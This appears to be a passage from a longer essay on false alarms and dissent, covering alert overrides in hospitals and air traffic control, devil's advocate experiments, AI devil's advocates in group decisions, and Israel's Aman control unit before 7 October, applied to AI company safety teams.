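Hospital prescribing software frequently warns clinicians about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) examined three years of alerts at a large American teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts in those three categories. Across all the types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

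The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, so those alerts mostly wasted clinicians' time. But only about 2% of overrides were appropriate when the alert suggested a change because of a patient's poor kidney function. Clinicians may learn from the useless alerts to dismiss the useful ones, but the figures alone can't establish this, since a clinician may override an alert for many other reasons.

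Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alarms. Their software sounds an alert when two aircraft may come too close. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 such alerts at American control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

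A likely reason for the difference is that controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge the danger themselves. They use the alert as a second opinion. A busy clinician has to stop and look through the patient's records to check an alert, but can override it with a click.

### Probability matching

When people cannot check an alarm, they often respond at roughly the rate they believe alarms are real, so someone who thinks a quarter of alarms are real would respond to about a quarter of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. Lim and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Bliss (1995) that found it in responses to alarms of varying reliability.

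Responding to alarms only as often as they are right is usually a mistake, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. If the alarms all look alike and one is worth heeding, the rest are too. Suppose an alarm is right 75% of the time and the two possible errors are equally bad. A person who always responds makes the correct choice 75% of the time. A person who responds to a random 75% of alarms is correct only 62.5% of the time, which is 0.75 × 0.75 for the real alarms they heed plus 0.25 × 0.25 for the false ones they ignore.

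In the earlier example with 2,000 launches, 29.6% of the selective team's objections concern dangerous launches. An executive who matched that rate would act on 80 of the 270 objections. If the harm from a dangerous launch is 10 times the cost of a delay, the company would lose about 843 units, compared with 470 if the executive heeded every objection and 1,000 if the executive ignored them all. Matching would therefore remove most of the benefit of a good safety team. With the routine objector, the company would lose 1,048 units by matching, slightly more than by ignoring the team.

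Acting on only some objections makes sense if the executive can tell which launches are dangerous. An executive who somehow acted on only the 80 objections to dangerous launches would lose just 280 units. Partial compliance is therefore a fault only if the executive chooses by how many delays the company has already put up with, rather than by the evidence.

### A few objections a year

In these studies, false alarms usually weaken people's response to later warnings only modestly, if at all. People discount warnings most when alerts are frequent, look alike and interrupt other work, as in the hospital. They discount them less when they can check the danger themselves or when precautions are a small burden compared with the harm.

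Explaining a false alarm probably helps as well. Mackie (2023) says in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, that people's response to the next warning usually does not fall if they understand why the false alarm happened. The evidence for this is weaker than for adding probabilities, but people do differ in what they think a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define one, 41% described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, while 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few of these said that forecasters lied. The Weather Service has no regular way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. A safety team could easily tell an executive which test result had worried it and what later evidence had removed the concern.

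A nurse who sees dozens of automatic alerts a day soon learns how often they are right but has only seconds for each. An executive who hears a few argued objections a year can spend an afternoon questioning the team but has too few cases to judge its record. Even if the company always found out whether an objection was right, four in a row from the selective team would all prove false about 25% of the time, compared with about 81% for the routine objector. A year of false alarms is therefore only modest evidence about which kind of team the company has.

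In this respect the executive is more like the residents in the southeastern surveys, whose counties had two or three tornado warnings a year and whose beliefs about false alarms were almost unrelated to the actual record. An executive's sense that the safety team "always objects" could be just as unreliable. It may also be slow to change. In a simulation of flood warnings by Sawada and colleagues, trust mattered more where floods were rare, but accurate warnings that could restore it were also rare there. The simulation assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it can't show that they do. Restoring trust would be even harder for a team that warns of unprecedented harms.

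Executives may discount repeated warnings more than the weather studies suggest. Delaying a launch is much more disruptive than sheltering for half an hour, so a small loss of confidence is more likely to change an executive's decision than a resident's. An executive may well also suspect that a safety team wants slower development, whereas few people think forecasters want tornadoes to disrupt their day.

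The hospital evidence applies more directly to safety staff. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches relies on staff to check automated flags. If most of the flags are false, those staff may come to dismiss them the way clinicians dismiss drug alerts, and could then fail to report a real danger.

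## Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a plan whatever they believe. This person would oppose a good plan as readily as a bad one, so the likelihood ratio of their objection is exactly 1, slightly worse than the routine objector's 1.05. A decision-maker therefore learns nothing from the mere fact that a devil's advocate objects. The role can help only if their arguments are good or if hearing them makes people think harder.

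Psychologists have run experiments comparing devil's advocates, who are assigned to disagree, with authentic dissenters, who hold the view they state. The comparison matters for safety teams because colleagues may come to treat a team that always objects as a devil's advocate, even when its members believe their objections.

### Why organisations assign someone to disagree

Groups often settle on an answer early. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth told Schlitz that the first-ballot majority in real juries predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. Nemeth argues that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to think for themselves.

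The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587. This official argued against each candidate for sainthood so that the Church would hear everything bad about them before it decided. The Church abolished the post in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his criticism and decided it was irrelevant. Other institutions have adopted the idea, including Israeli military intelligence, which has a standing unit for it.

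Part of the appeal of an assigned critic is that they seem to offer the benefits of disagreement without the bad feeling, since colleagues have no reason to resent someone for doing as they were told. But constantly playing the antagonist is difficult, both operationally and personally, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). Assigned critics also have little to gain from pressing an unpopular case and may let the majority win the argument, according to a book extract in Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*.

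### The same script from two kinds of dissenter

In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues gave every dissenter the same arguments, which ruled out differences in effort. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. The researchers knew from earlier testing that everyone would favour a low award, and all participants chose less than $150,000. Each participant then read prewritten messages attributed to the other three. Two of these supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for a high award,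 or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter weighed both sides and produced the most ideas that were their own rather than paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view than the authentic dissenter's group did, which Nemeth calls bolstering. After hearing the case against their position, they seemed to be persuading themselves that they had been right.

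One possible explanation was that participants could not tell what the advocate really thought. The second experiment, by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem that groups of four discussed over eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every condition. The participants believed one of four things about this person:

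- that the dissenter sincerely disagreed and nobody had assigned a role
- that the dissenter was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown
- that the dissenter was a devil's advocate who privately agreed with the majority
- that the dissenter was a devil's advocate who also believed the assigned position

The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones than any form of devil's advocacy. What the group knew about the advocate's private opinion made no difference on any measure. Asking someone to play the role removed the benefit even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the arguments.

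That last condition most closely resembles the situation of a safety reviewer, who usually believes the objection but is also paid to look for problems. If the finding applies to safety teams, an executive who introduces the team as "the people whose job is to say no" may weaken its sincere warnings. However, the experimenter told the advocate which side to take, while a company asks a safety team for an assessment that could go either way. Colleagues can see that it could when the team sometimes approves a launch. If the team never does, it looks more like an assigned advocate.

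Nemeth's explanation is that listeners have no reason to engage with someone who is acting, because they cannot change an actor's mind. A sincere and persistent opponent forces them to consider that they may be wrong. She thinks a company can come close to this effect without a real dissenter by making the people who made a decision argue seriously against it. Her example is the investment firm Finchwood Capital, where staff who have chosen a share to buy spend several days writing a paper on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She offers no test of whether the firm invests better as a result.

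The 2001 experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions. Neither showed that authentic dissent leads groups to the right answer more often, and there is no right answer when setting an award for pain and suffering. Participants also could not question the dissenter freely, as an executive can. No direct replication seems to have appeared, although a 2025 CV from Grand Valley State University lists a new comparison of assigned and authentic dissent, by Smith and Murray, as in preparation.

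### Managers who already disagree

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a German experiment whose participants had more experience of organisational decisions and could talk to each other. They were 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Each participant first chose between alternatives alone. The researchers then formed groups of three. In some groups all the members had made the same choice, and in others one member had chosen differently from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate and some did not.

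Researchers measured whether a group looked mainly for information that supported the option it already preferred. Groups with a real disagreement showed less of this bias than groups that agreed and used a devil's advocate. In this line of research, devil's advocacy also reduced the bias, but by less. Confidence appeared to explain much of the effect, which suggests that people search more evenly when a colleague's honest disagreement makes them less sure of themselves.

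This evidence is more useful to a company than a count of thoughts, because what executives ask to see before a launch affects what they can learn. If all the executives favour a launch, they may ask for the test results that support it, and appointing one of them to argue against it would only partly correct this.

Assigned and authentic dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. Participants stated individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, and the researchers again formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both disagreement and a devil's advocate, probably because the procedure gave the member who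 already had doubts a legitimate occasion to voice them. A fixed agenda slot for objections at an AI company might similarly help a reviewer with a real concern, though it would do little if everyone already agreed.

### Evidence in favour of assigned dissent

Research on strategic planning has found more favorable results for the devil's advocate. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had groups of fast-rising middle managers work on planning problems by seeking consensus, using a devil's advocate, or using dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Both forms of assigned dissent led to significantly better decisions than consensus did. Members of the dissent groups also re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept the group's decision.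 The results did not differ between the two forms of dissent.

Fifty years of similar research have produced mixed results. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies, along with Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the same techniques. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments used mostly students and left out leadership, which clearly played a part in the real organisations. This is a serious gap for research on safety teams, because their advice goes to someone who can reject it.

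Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a loosely defined planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. Among participants who scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several angles, the devil's advocate groups also made worse recommendations and shared the work less equally. Because every group had assigned dissent, the experiment could not show whether either method was better than none.

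These results conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. The planning researchers mostly compared a devil's advocate with no critic, and often found the advocate better. Nemeth and the German researchers compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter and found the advocate worse. The bolstering result is harder to reconcile with the planning studies, but it comes from scripted messages, whereas a live advocate can notice a weak reply and press the point.

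Authentic dissent also has drawbacks, which may not show up in laboratory experiments. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on disagreement among top managers about their company's strategy. More disagreement went with worse outcomes. It damaged relationships and disrupted how managers exchanged and combined information. Poor outcomes may also cause some of the disagreement, since managers have more to argue about when a company is in trouble. The disagreements also concerned the whole firm's direction, which is more likely to divide managers into lasting camps than a dispute over one product's test results. Even so, executives who work with the same dissenters for years may benefit less from them than strangers in a short experiment do.

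### AI systems as devil's advocates

Recent experiments have assigned the role of devil's advocate to AI systems, which can keep objecting without fatigue or risk to a career. Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model in that role could improve a group's risk predictions under the right conditions. Later work suggests that the effect depends a good deal on when the system objects and whether people think the objection comes from a person.

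Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative. After each message, a model rated how useful each action would be from 0 to 100, and the facilitator spoke only if one scored above 70. The score for playing devil's advocate rose when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives.

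All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the facilitator and in 56.5% of those with it. The selective devil's advocate may not account for all of this large gain, because the groups also received summaries and prompts. The participants were strangers who met once, and none of them had authority over the others.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied dissent in groups with unequal authority in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a cautious option and the junior a bold one, the reverse of the usual dispute over an AI launch. In one condition, an AI system posted a counterargument after every eight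 messages, regardless of how the discussion was going. Juniors in that condition were somewhat more satisfied, but across the experiment the final decision still matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

In another condition, the junior could privately send an objection to the system, which reworded it and posted it as its own, alongside counterarguments it generated automatically. The seniors could not tell which messages came from a person. Lee and colleagues expected this to protect juniors. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. According to the project's follow-up paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), the seniors discounted the AI's messages because no human had written them, so the juniors saw their views ignored.

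A sincere objection thus lost its force when it arrived among routine ones. The same signal dilution could happen in a company where a researcher's serious concern reaches leadership as one more entry in an automatically generated list of risks. Anonymous objections have a related disadvantage, since a listener who cannot see that a person holds a view has less reason to take it seriously.

Frequent challenge may also wear people out. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a paper on a similar AI devil's advocate, thought it better to decide without the system if the outcome would be the same either way, because that took less energy. The paper proposes that moderate challenge improves decisions and keeps people willing to use the system, while too much overloads them until they stop using it. This is a hypothesis based partly on interviews,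 and the paper does not test how much challenge is too much.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* gives evidence of what happens when people mistake an assigned critic for a real one. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed supportive or contrarian AI teammates in three-person chats without telling the 905 human participants, who recognised an AI only 31% of the time. Adding one contrarian AI to two humans lowered psychological safety (the feeling that one can speak up without being punished for it) by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with all-human groups. Independent ratings of the discussion fell by even more.

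Yet people in those groups improved more than people in all-human groups on an analytical task, which was to rank salvaged items by how useful they would be after a crash in the cold. The gain was nearly 0.9 of a standard deviation. There was no such gain in creative writing or an ethical dilemma, and groups with two contrarian AIs and one human showed no clear gain either. The result fits Nemeth's view that disagreement stimulates thought when listeners believe it, but Yan and colleagues did not test that view by comparing these groups with ones where everyone knew the contrarian was an AI. The result is also a reason not to judge a safety team by how pleasant its meetings are, since the participants who disliked the discussion most may have learned the most from it.

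### Why consistent dissenters gain influence

Research on minority influence seems to contradict the idea of signal dilution, which holds that an objection loses value as it becomes predictable. In that research, a few dissenters are most persuasive when they do not waver.

In the classic experiment, from 1969, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of six in which two members were accomplices who called every slide green. The other four answered "green" 8.42% of the time, while people in groups without accomplices called the slides blue. Accomplices who called some of the slides blue had no influence. Those who always said "green" had more influence than the group's answers showed. In a later test with shades between blue and green, most participants had shifted towards calling them green.

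The slides were blue, so the dissenters were wrong, but their consistency still made them influential. The experiment therefore concerns how people react to an objection, not how much they should learn from it.

Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, looked at what kind of consistency matters. In their second experiment, 91 female students heard three recorded lists of 14 words and wrote down the first category they noticed. The lists were arranged so that everyone would notice fruits. Some students then learned that one member of their group of four had answered differently. Afterwards, all the students tried to recall the 42 words, and then 30 words from a new list.

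| What the dissenter noticed on the three lists | Original words recalled | New words recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, birds, birds | 50% | 58% |
| Birds, tools, birds | 46% | 53% |
| Birds, fruits, birds | 43% | 47% |
| No information about others' answers | 46% | 51% |

Only the dissenter who said "birds" every time improved recall significantly. The second row is the most interesting for safety teams, because this dissenter disagreed with the majority on every list but changed position, and recall did not improve significantly. A reviewer who opposes one launch over cybersecurity, the next over biological risk and a third over poor documentation may similarly look like someone who wants to object and finds a reason afterwards, even if each launch had a different fault.

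The evidence is weak, however. The overall difference between conditions fell just short of statistical significance, and the advantage of the consistent dissenter over no information was significant only on a one-sided test. People who heard the shifting dissenter recalled slightly more than those who heard nothing. The task was also to remember a list of words, which is very different from judging a risk.

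### One position on one launch, or an objection to every launch

The contradiction mostly comes from treating two kinds of consistency as one. A safety team can hold one position on one question, as when it says at five meetings in a row that a model should wait until it passes a particular test. It can also give the same answer to different questions, as when it opposes five different models in a row. Minority-influence experiments support the first kind of consistency, while signal dilution is a problem with the second.

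Repeating an objection adds little evidence by itself. If the selective team repeated its objection a week later, an executive who counted the repeat as a second independent warning would raise the estimated probability of danger from 29.6% to 77%, which is far too high.

A team's persistence carries information if the team is more likely to back down when it is wrong. Suppose the executive answers each objection with further evidence, and the team then withdraws half of its objections to safe launches but only a tenth of those to dangerous ones. This leaves 72 objections to dangerous launches and 95 to safe ones, out of an original 270. If an objection survives this exchange, the probability that the launch is dangerous rises to 43%. If the team never withdraws anything, the executive learns from its persistence only that the team is stubborn.

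A 1974 experiment described in the 1990 paper by Nemeth and colleagues points to a form of consistency that avoids the problem. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki counted dissenters as consistent if their answers varied regularly with some property of what they saw, and as inconsistent if their answers varied at random. The consistent dissenters had more influence, even though they did not always give the same answer. A safety team can be consistent in this sense by applying one published standard to every model, which will lead it to oppose some launches and approve others. Executives can then see that the team is committed to the standard, and each objection still distinguishes one launch from another.

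An overridden objection may also have more effect than the decision suggests. In a 1974 study of injury compensation by Nemeth and Wachtler, none of the other participants moved towards a lone dissenter during the discussion, but their private judgements and views on related cases changed substantially. An executive might therefore reject a safety team's advice on one model and be more careful with the next. The team would see only the override, and could wrongly conclude that it needs to object more often.

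### The same dissenter over many decisions

Researchers have largely not tested whether authentic dissent remains effective when it is constant. Most of the experiments described here lasted less than two hours and used groups of three to six people, often strangers. None of the participants had heard the same colleague object for a year. Nemeth's eight rounds of discussion all concerned one management problem, and her consistent minority disagreed three times.

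The planning experiment by Schweiger and colleagues comes closer to testing routine dissent, because managers used their assigned method more than once. With experience, they made better decisions, re-examined their assumptions more, reacted more favourably and finished sooner. This is evidence against the idea that people quickly start to ignore a devil's advocate. But the consensus groups also improved with experience, so some of the gain probably came from practice at the task. The managers also knew that the method required criticism, and had no reason to wonder whether the critic was biased.

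A suitable experiment would keep one sincere dissenter in a group for dozens of decisions, let the group see how some of them turned out, and vary how often the dissenter objected. The icy-roads experiment had nearly this design, with 60 nights of advice from a computer, and the computer aid that warned almost every night lost much of its influence. But the computer gave no reasons. A person who argues for each objection might hold people's attention for longer, or might exhaust their patience sooner because they can blame a person for the delays.

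## Standing red teams and devil's advocate units

Since 1974, Israeli military intelligence (Aman) has had a unit that argues against its own assessments. In September 2023 the head of the unit warned that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel. The warnings made no visible difference to Israel's defences before Hamas attacked on 7 October, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

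Signal dilution may not fully explain why the unit's warning drew little notice. The unit's job was to disagree, and it had done so before, but analysts and soldiers with no such job also gave warnings, some of them far more detailed, and their superiors dismissed those too.

### A unit created to disagree

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had seen their preparations but explained them away because it was convinced that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a body inside Aman to challenge such convictions, and Aman created its control department the following year. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, the unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true", and its staff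 see the same intelligence as the research division they criticise.

*Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew study by three of the department's former officers, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, is the fullest account of its work and was published by the Israeli army's publishing house. In the years the study covers, colonels headed the department, and some of its papers reached the prime minister's office. The department wrote many dozens of papers a year, but only a handful were formal "Ipcha" papers, which build the best case against the prevailing assessment whether or not the department's head believes that case. Under a procedure from 2008, the research division had to answer each formal paper in writing, and the head of Aman or of the research division had to chair a discussion of it.

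The department chose only a few assessments a year to attack formally, so it was not a routine objector in the strict sense. Its choice of assessments could be informative even if whoever wrote the attack did not believe the argument.

By 2023 the department had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from an American defence research institute. Avner Barnea, a former senior official of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, writes in *"Hamas Is Deterred" as Wishful Thinking* that the commission's recommendation had melted away in recent years.

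### What is known of its record

The former officers describe these cases:

| Question | The department's view | What happened | How others responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leaving Lebanon bring more attacks on Israel? (1998–2000) | Attacks would fall, at least for some years | Attacks along the border fell after Israel withdrew in May 2000 | Aman debated the papers and kept its view, but the prime minister's office was receptive |
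| Did the Lebanese group Hezbollah have anti-ship missiles? (2003) | Existing reports suggested that it did | A missile hit an Israeli ship in July 2006 and killed four people | Naval intelligence drafted a rebuttal but never sent it |
| Was Syria building a nuclear reactor? (2006) | Syrian nuclear work was at an early stage | Israel bombed a nearly complete reactor in September 2007 | The department was wrong |
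| Would power pass smoothly in Egypt? (2010) | The army might resist, and public anger was building | Mass protests brought down President Mubarak in February 2011 | The research division sent no written reply and held no formal discussion |
| Would President Assad of Syria survive the uprising? (2011) | Probably | He stayed in power until December 2024 | The research division dropped its contrary forecast a year later |

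The table may overstate the department's accuracy. Its own officers chose the cases, and they say that each story is one side's testimony. Nobody has published a list of all its papers with their outcomes, so it is impossible to say how often it attacked correct assessments, a figure needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Al Majalla argues explicitly that the unit's signal was diluted. It says the unit was bound to be wrong most of the time, because it had to contradict one of the world's best intelligence services, and that senior officials effectively stopped listening. This is commentary and includes no count to support it. A unit that is usually wrong can also still be worth heeding, as the selective safety team was.

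Some evidence suggests that the department did not simply contradict everything. In January 2011, a week before the Egyptian revolution, researchers asked its officers what they personally expected. The officers said that an orderly succession was most likely, as the research division believed, but that the risk of upheaval from mass protest was higher than the division thought. Their answer was more informative than the formal paper because it separated what they believed from the case they had been arguing.

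Shmuel Even and colleagues concede that the department was much better at analysis than persuasion and had little power to change assessments or army policy. They suggest that this may be inherent in a small unit whose role is to warn, and add that people get used to warnings. They also note that on Lebanon the department reasoned from Hezbollah's interests with little supporting intelligence, which its opponents repeatedly used against it in debate.

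The officers would judge their unit by its influence on how senior officers and researchers think, rather than by its accuracy. They argue that if a small department regularly outperformed the research division, the army should replace the division with it. They would consider the unit worth its negligible cost even if it were right only a few times. Judging the unit by its influence is reasonable, but nobody has measured this kind of influence, and if the unit prevented a mistake by making a researcher more careful, there would be almost no evidence of it.

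### A letter without an answer and a building by a river

Two of these cases show more clearly why one dissenting view had an effect and another did not.

In April 2003 Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers. To illustrate a method of reasoning, he asked whether Hezbollah could threaten Israel's navy. He then searched the intelligence databases and found several reports of coastal missiles, some pointing to the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence but received no reply. In a draft it never sent, naval intelligence accepted that the reports existed but saw no logic in Iran giving such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation.

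Kashi looked for new evidence every month but did not raise the matter with the navy again. After the missile struck in 2006, the first inquiry blamed a lack of intelligence. Kashi learned of the inquiry by chance, attended it and described his letter. The army then redid that part of the investigation. Shmuel Even and colleagues ask whether sending an assessment was enough, or whether the department should have checked what the navy did with it.

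The discovery of the Syrian reactor depended on a dissenter inside the research division. In January 2006 a major responsible for nuclear research proposed that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor. He was afraid of looking ridiculous, so he called his paper "outside the box" and presented it as material for brainstorming and a kind of devil's advocacy. Many colleagues thought that someone in his branch had lost his mind. Weeks before conclusive proof arrived, an outside expert accused him in front of his own officers of hallucinating and misleading the country.

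The laboratory results on devil's advocates suggest that his disguise would have made people less likely to engage with his argument, though it did give him a way to speak. His paper also ended with a recommendation that others could test without trusting him or sharing his theory, which was to search the area for suspicious buildings close to the river. Aman's imagery analysts did so and identified the right building within months.

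### The warnings of September 2023

What is publicly known about the unit's warnings comes mainly from a letter that its head wrote on 3 December 2023, almost two months after the attack. Israel's Channel 12 reported the letter in January 2024, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises the report. The officer, whom it does not name, said that he gave the same warning four times:

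- on 21 September, in a written note
- on 26 September, in a second note
- on 26 September, in a speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment session
- on 27 September, at a weekly discussion before the head of military intelligence

He said both notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". In them, he challenged the basic assessment that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation because it saw the strategic situation turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

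The published passages explain why Hamas might want to fight, but they do not mention its training or plans, or give a date, place, method or scale for the confrontation. According to Channel 12's headline, which Hanauer and Connell cite in translation, the officer said he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". Even a reader who believed every word might have prepared for a raid rather than for the thousands of attackers who crossed the border.

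The letter was also written after the events by someone with an obvious interest in showing that he had spoken up, and the notes themselves are not public. Wagner (2024), in *Israel’s Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, urges caution about all the leaks of that period. He thinks the material is genuine but that somebody selected it to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the politicians'.

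In *Between Two Failures*, a later comparison of 1973 and 2023, Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of Israeli intelligence, says that nobody of middle or senior rank is known to have challenged the view that Hamas was deterred. This is hard to reconcile with the letter. He may not have counted the devil's advocate's notes as a challenge, or he may have doubted the account of them. In either case, the notes left little trace in the record, though they supposedly reached every decision-maker.

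### Warnings from people with no duty to dissent

On the whole, leaders paid no more attention to people who weren't assigned to dissent than they did to the unit, so the unit's role was probably not the main reason they ignored it.

The most detailed warnings came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Press reports call her V. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, which it called Jericho Wall, and V reported that Hamas was practising for it. One exercise ended with fighters taking over a mock kibbutz and waving flags on the roof of its synagogue. A colleague called her report "golden intelligence", according to The Jerusalem Post, but a lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario sounded imaginary. She sent another warning, that "the sword is coming", to several officers, including the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, shortly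 before the attack.

In the weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 produced a report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, according to Harding's *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (2024). Army sources told Israeli media that the unit had not sent this report to the most senior officers. The soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported people with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and finally almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell cite an account in which a commander threatened one of these soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

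Responsible officers got the same response when they raised the danger through normal channels. About two months before the attack, a section head on the Gaza Division's intelligence staff pointed out that Hamas's drills resembled Jericho Wall. According to Bar-Joseph, the division's intelligence officer called the scenario "not serious" and did not present it when the chief of staff visited a month later. Channel 12 reported that a Shin Bet informant had supplied the date of the attack. According to Wagner, the service considered this "not meaningful" because the source was new and unproven.

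Senior officials were not always heeded either. Between March and July 2023, Aman sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters, two of them from the head of its research division, warning that Israel's internal divisions were weakening its ability to deter enemies. In July the head of Shin Bet telephoned him to give a strategic warning of war. Netanyahu said that people were exaggerating the value of such warnings. These messages concerned Israel's enemies in general, and Aman still believed that Hamas did not want a large war, so they do not show that Aman's chiefs foresaw the attack.

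These comparisons are imperfect because V and the border soldiers were junior, and most of the soldiers were young women whose superiors, according to several accounts, did not take them seriously. Their warnings might have failed for reasons that did not apply to the head of a military intelligence unit. Still, leaders dismissed warnings from so many kinds of people that their neglect of the control department is weak evidence about its credibility in particular. They would probably have treated it the same way if it had never objected before.

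### Testing the explanations

Signal dilution may have contributed. The former officers' remark about people getting used to warnings and Al Majalla's account both support this, but they describe the unit's general standing. No recipient of the September notes has said in a published statement that they discounted the notes because they came from the unit.

Lack of authority explains more about V's case than about the control department's. V relied on superiors to pass her reports up, whereas the department could write to everyone, though it had no power to make them respond. The 2008 procedure was supposed to give it that power, but the research division had ignored the procedure over Egypt in 2010. Published accounts do not establish whether the 2023 notes were formal papers or whether anyone answered them.

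The burden of staying on alert mattered partly because the warning was vague about timing. Suppose a week on high alert does one unit of harm and an attack would do 1,000. If the army knows which week the attack would come, an alert is worthwhile once the probability of attack exceeds 0.1%. If the attack could come at any time in the next six months, the army needs 26 weeks of alert, and the threshold rises to 2.6%. That is still low, but Israeli planners expected any invasion to involve only a few dozen fighters, which made the harm look smaller and raised the threshold again.

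Acting on a warning could also expose secret sources. On the night of 6 October, Aman and the army's Southern Command received five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the army's inquiry found that officers put too much weight on hiding their sources from Hamas and too little on readiness. They did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division. But the inquiry also concluded that the army could have prepared better without exposing its sources, so the need to protect them cannot be the whole explanation.

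Scholars disagree about whether Israel had a specific warning. The abstract of *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, a peer-reviewed article, says there was no concrete warning. Bar-Joseph similarly thinks Israel lacked hard information about Hamas's decision to attack. But Yossi Kuperwasser argues in *The Perfect Storm* that the information was there and Aman misjudged its meaning. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a plan and repeated rehearsals are good evidence of what an enemy can do but weaker evidence of when it will act.

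The best-supported explanation is that the prevailing view was fixed. According to Michigan Public (2025), Shin Bet's own investigation found that Israel had known of a Hamas invasion plan since 2018 but had not considered it realistic. The army's inquiry, which Bar-Joseph quotes, blamed a research culture without criticism, doubt or debate, and its report on the final night described a "rigid mindset". All Israel News's account of a later review for the army also mentions a uniformity of opinion that reduced the number of reports. These inquiries are limited because the institutions were largely investigating themselves while the government resisted an independent state commission.

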